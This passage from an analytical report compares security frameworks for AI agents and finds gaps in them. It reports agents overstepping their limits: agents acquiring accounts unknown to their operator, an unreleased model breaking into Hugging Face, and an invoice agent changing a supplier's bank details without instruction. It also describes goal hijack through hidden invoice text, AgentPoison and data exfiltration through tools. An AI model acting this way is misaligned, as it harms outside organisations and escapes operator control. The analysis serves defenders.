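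They are also more pessimistic about containment. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Withdrawing the invoice agent's permissions works because the manufacturer issued them all. This method becomes less effective as an agent acquires accounts and machines that its operator doesn't know about, as OpenAI's agents had begun to do before they reached Hugging Face.

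The US agencies have since supplied some of what was missing. They have defined a control incident and recommend severity scoring and drills, which resemble the escalation protocols and regular exercises that Somani and colleagues wanted from developers. But each operator still sets its own threshold for an emergency. Somani and colleagues also asked governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees of AI developers who raise concerns. The agencies' document can't do either because it is voluntary.

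### The organisations that agents harm

The chief operating officer of Mitiga objects in TechRadar that the October guidance is mainly for laboratories, even though none of the outside organisations harmed in the incidents the laboratories disclosed was training or testing an agent at the time.

One reply is that victims already have guidance. Hugging Face could follow SP 800-61r3 without knowing that AI agents were responsible, and it cut the agents off before anyone identified them. Practice 8 is also meant to help victims, although its instructions are for laboratories.

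This reply is good on containment but weaker on evidence. The Mitiga executive points out that companies typically keep logs for 90 days, while some laboratories took about that long or longer to tell anyone. The Medicare breach happened on 18 June. With 90-day retention, Services Australia would have begun losing that day's logs around 16 September, the day after its staff confirmed the weakness. With the same retention, a company that Google's model breached in May would have had no logs of the breach left when Google confirmed it about four months later. Keeping the logs of important accounts for a year would solve most of this problem, though it would require some extra storage.

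Another gap is that Practice 6.4 tells a laboratory to revoke only credentials "under the organization's control". This limit is unavoidable, since OpenAI can't change Hugging Face's passwords, but the victim then has to replace every stolen credential itself. It can do that properly only if the laboratory's notice lists what the agent took.

The notice also has to reach somebody who will act on it, and OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unopened at first. Nelson and colleagues already recommend that organisations give outsiders a way to report possible incidents and attend carefully to those reports. A self-assessment from SANS Institute, a security training organisation, includes a question on whether an organisation knows whom to call, what to request and what it owes its customers if a vendor's internal test breaches its systems. Few response plans would have covered this a year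 ago.

So the objection is largely right, though the missing advice would fill a few pages without needing a new framework. NIST may not supply it soon. ExecutiveGov reports that future phases of the work may address the training and evaluation of agentic AI, which would again be guidance for developers. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. The board could give victims an account independent of the company responsible.

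Companies that use agents can also be harmed by another company's agent. The valve maker never chose to deal with an AI agent, but it is short $40,000 because of one. The manufacturer owes it prompt payment and an honest explanation, and should check whether the agent changed any of the valve maker's other details.

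## Do other frameworks fill the gaps?

A company that finds the CSF's coverage of AI agents too limited can add other frameworks, but they mostly share its strengths and weaknesses. They cover hijacked agents and dishonest staff fairly well. Of the five best-known alternatives, only a list of risks from OWASP, a security community, has an entry specifically for agents that act on their own.

### What each framework lists

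ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is an international standard for managing information security through policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and audits. An annex lists organisational, people, physical and technological controls. The people controls include screening and discipline, so the standard addresses dishonest employees more directly than the CSF does. An outside auditor can certify a company against the standard, and many customers ask for the certificate. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a certificate is evidence that a company has a management system, not that it is secure. The software company SolarWinds held one throughout the period when attackers had compromised the system it used to build its software.

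ISO/IEC 42001:2023 applies the same approach to AI. It requires an organisation that develops or uses AI to assign responsibilities, assess risks and consider the effects on people. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first certifiable standard for managing AI.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) is voluntary. In a 2020 law, Congress told NIST to write it, and NIST released it in January 2023 after 18 months of drafting, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). Like the CSF, it divides its functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) into subcategories. It also describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, reliability, security and fairness. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that NIST is revising the framework. In July 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile with twelve risk areas and more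 than 200 suggested actions. This profile is also voluntary, although *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it "mandates" several measures for agents.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems organised by tactics (an attacker's aims) and techniques (ways of achieving them). In May, MITRE (2026) reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques for agents and language models. Zenity, a vendor that worked on these entries with MITRE, describes one in which an attacker gets an agent to send data out through the agent's own tools, for example by emailing it or writing it into a customer record. ATLAS includes some mitigations, but the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that it prescribes no controls or governance practices, so a company has to combine it with another framework.

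MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes its tactics in terms of what "the adversary" is trying to do, even when the agent is highly autonomous. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) describes incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can work without continuous human oversight. MITRE mapped these incidents to ATLAS to find the techniques that adversaries rely on most. An investigator could also use ATLAS to describe what an agent did without instructions, but it would not help explain why.

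OWASP's list is the newest of the five, released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises its ten risks, coded ASI01 to ASI10, and gives real examples of six. ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, fits the invoice with hidden text. ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, comes closest to the clerk who uses the agent's permissions. ASI10, Rogue Agents, covers "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", which would include an agent that edits a supplier's record to get an invoice through.

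Second-hand versions of the list can omit that last case. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines rogue agents as "compromised or malicious" and says they act as autonomous insider threats. The accounts payable agent is neither compromised nor malicious, so a company that relied on this definition could fail to count it as a rogue agent.

The ratings in this table are judgements based on what each framework covers, not test results.

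| Framework and edition | What it lists | Certifiable? | Insider misuse | Hijacked agent | Uninstructed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSF 2.0 (2024) | Security outcomes | No | Partial: access and monitoring of staff | Partial: access, monitoring and response | Weak: a company can record the risk, but no outcome covers testing for it |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Management duties and security controls | Yes | Good: also covers screening and discipline | Partial: general security controls | Weak: the agent's access is valid |
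| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Management duties for AI | Yes | Partial: rules for responsible use | Partial: general risk assessment | Partial: the company must assess AI risks but chooses which actions to examine |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 (2023) | Outcomes for managing AI risks | No | Weak: concerned mainly with the AI system | Partial: security is one of seven characteristics | Partial: safety and reliability are two of the seven |
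| MITRE ATLAS, release 2026.07 | Attack techniques | No | Partial: if the employee attacks or exploits the AI | Good: many specific techniques | Weak: assumes an adversary |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025) | Risks, with mitigations | No | Partial: abuse of identity and privileges | Good: first on the list | Good as a description: has its own entry |

### How a company can follow several frameworks and still have a gap

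Some of these frameworks overlap heavily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* matches the CSF's Detect function to ISO 27001's controls on logging and monitoring, and its Respond function to the controls on incident management. A company that adds ISO 27001 to the CSF therefore gets more detail and an outside audit, but little new about agents.

Combining a security standard with an AI standard looks more promising. Suppose the manufacturer holds both ISO certificates. Its security manager is responsible for ISO 27001 and checks that the accounts payable agent has its own account, that outsiders can't get in and that the logs work. A data manager is responsible for ISO 42001 and checks that the agent reads invoices accurately and that staff can understand its output.

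The agent then copies the out-of-date bank number from the valve maker's invoice into the supplier's record. The security manager's system shows an authorised account making a permitted change. The agent does very well on the data manager's accuracy test because it copied every digit correctly. Neither manager was checking whether the agent should have used the number, and each could reasonably have thought this was the other's job.

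Security standards mainly protect systems and information from misuse, while AI standards mainly govern the quality of a system's output and its effects on people. Either kind could cover an agent that does harm with valid access. If the agent enters a false bank number, for example, it damages the integrity of the company's information and also produces an unsafe result. But the case can still be missed, because a company can pass both its security and AI audits even if neither manager has listed it as a risk.

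Even a company that notices the problem gets little practical help from the AI standards. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) notes that ISO 42001 and the AI RMF set out what to govern and monitor, but not how to block an unsafe tool call or what evidence to keep for replaying a disputed action. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes how existing frameworks handle growing autonomy while an agent is running, though it promotes its own framework. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for new standards that cover task alignment and execution boundaries, or roughly, whether an agent keeps to its task and where it may act.

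The manufacturer doesn't have to wait for them. It can add "agent changes payment data without instruction" to its list of risks and make one person responsible for it. That person would decide whether the agent may edit supplier records and would test how it handles a faulty invoice. This takes an afternoon and would satisfy both standards.

### Studies that measured coverage

Several studies have tried to measure how well frameworks cover AI risks. They count quite different things, so their percentages aren't comparable.

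*Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Metin, Karaca and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the CSF, but it doesn't produce a score. It reviews 30 academic papers on attacks and defences, selected from 337 records (134 of them duplicates) found in three databases in August 2025. It sorts the findings by what an attack targets (an agent's reasoning, its tools, its memory or its dealings with other agents) and then assigns defences to the six CSF functions.

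Some of the resulting advice is sensible. Under Identify, a company would list an agent's tools and the documents it draws on as assets. Under Respond, Metin and colleagues recommend treating incidents "more like automated insider threats than compromised servers" and revoking individual tools during an incident. Other ideas are more speculative, such as "police" agents that watch other agents and "doctor" agents that correct them. A doctor agent built on the same model could have the same fault as the agent it is correcting. The paper also places lessons learned under RC.IM, a category that NIST dropped in version 2.0 when it moved improvement to Identify. Metin and colleagues have not tested the adapted framework, and they say it needs empirical validation before it could inform an official profile.

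*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. Five researchers read three AI governance documents line by line: the AI RMF, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's privacy regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They found 136 recommendations that could weaken security if a company followed them as written. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset.

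That percentage doesn't mean what it appears to mean. To calculate it, Madhavan and colleagues divided the number of concerns they rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns. It therefore measures how serious they thought the problems were, and gives no indication of what share of all AI risks the framework covers. The published percentages also don't match the counts in the text of the paper's first version:

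| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

The three documents are nearly equal by the paper's own counts, so the ICO toolkit no longer looks much worse than the others. The abstract of Madhavan and colleagues' July 2025 revision still gives the published figures. The study remains useful as a list of vague passages, such as the AI RMF's undefined "acceptable limits". It is less useful on agents because the researchers did the work between May 2023 and May 2024.

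Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against each of 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. To compile the threats, they had an AI model generate about 1,700 candidates, which one certified specialist reviewed, and grouped the results into nine categories. OWASP's work on agents scored highest overall, at 65.3%.

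These scores are hard to interpret, because Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. A possible explanation is that each percentage is an average score divided by the maximum of 3. If so, OWASP's average is about 1.96, just under the study's minimum expected score of 2, and a framework with the lowest score of 1 on every threat would still get 33%. The ranking is more believable than the percentages, because a list written for agents should do best on threats to agents. Non-determinism, where an agent may act differently each time it gets the same task, had the lowest average of the nine categories, at 1.231, and is the category most relevant to uninstructed actions.

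*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) compares five frameworks, including the CSF, the AI RMF and both ISO standards. It finds that the CSF doesn't address staff who use AI without approval. That is too harsh, because a company can apply the CSF's outcomes on outgoing data and staff monitoring to chatbots. The paper also misattributes GV.OC-04, a CSF code, to the AI RMF, so its other ratings need checking.

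### What expert mapping can and can't show

All of these studies rely on people reading documents and matching one list to another, which is a good way to find omissions. If several careful readers search a framework for anything on agents that act without instruction and find nothing, the topic is very probably missing. A match is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the framework mentions a relevant control. The five researchers in Madhavan and colleagues' study agreed closely about which passages were a concern, scoring 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they read the documents in the same way, but not that any control would stop an attack.

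Mappings are least convincing when developers map their own systems. *SentinelAgent* (2026) presents a system for controlling how agents delegate work and claims that it fully covers nine of OWASP's ten risks. The paper admits that a reworded attack can evade detection for the tenth, goal hijacking. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) matches the layers of its own framework to the tactics in ATLAS, without running any attacks, and says this helps confirm that the framework "effectively addresses" them.

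*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) shows how often safeguards can be matched to attacks without being tested against them. It reviews 98 sources on malicious attacks against agents and records 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack.

| Evidence for the safeguard against that attack | Links | Share of all 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 382 | 58% |
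| Tested, limited protection | 139 | 21% |
| Tested, partial protection | 107 | 16% |
| Tested, strong protection | 32 | 5% |

For example, an attack called AgentPoison plants text in the documents that an agent searches. Researchers tested a filter that removes odd-looking text and found that it gave only limited protection, though an expert could reasonably match this defence to the attack.

The figures from Truong-Le and colleagues show that a spreadsheet with every box filled in is weak evidence of security. But a company can't infer from them that any safeguard it picks has a 5% chance of working well, because the sources may overrepresent new attacks that existing defences don't stop, and several links can come from the same paper. The figures are also of little use for judging uninstructed actions, because Truong-Le and colleagues excluded ordinary model errors. Companies may struggle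 to find advice on recovery, since only two of the 452 safeguards in the review are for recovery, compared with 247 for prevention.

The same applies to controls against an agent's own mistakes. Almost any mapping would list human approval as a safeguard against harmful actions, yet the people in Anthropic's test missed most of the dangerous commands. A manufacturer can get better evidence than a mapping provides by running its staged invoices with a control on and then off, and comparing how often the agent edits the supplier's record.

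### AI developers' own safety frameworks

The largest AI developers have also written their own safety frameworks. These typically set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Early versions dealt mostly with public releases, but later ones also cover some use of models inside the company.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to significant agents that only OpenAI uses, if they are a substantial advance in capability. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

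This is an improvement, because a developer's own staff usually get the newest models first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. But a check before deployment can come too late. An unreleased model carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing the model.

Capability thresholds are also a poor guide for companies that use agents. An agent with permission to edit a supplier's record and prepare a payment can send $40,000 to the wrong account, even if it has no dangerous capabilities. The developer can't assess that risk in advance, because the manufacturer using the agent decides which permissions it gets.
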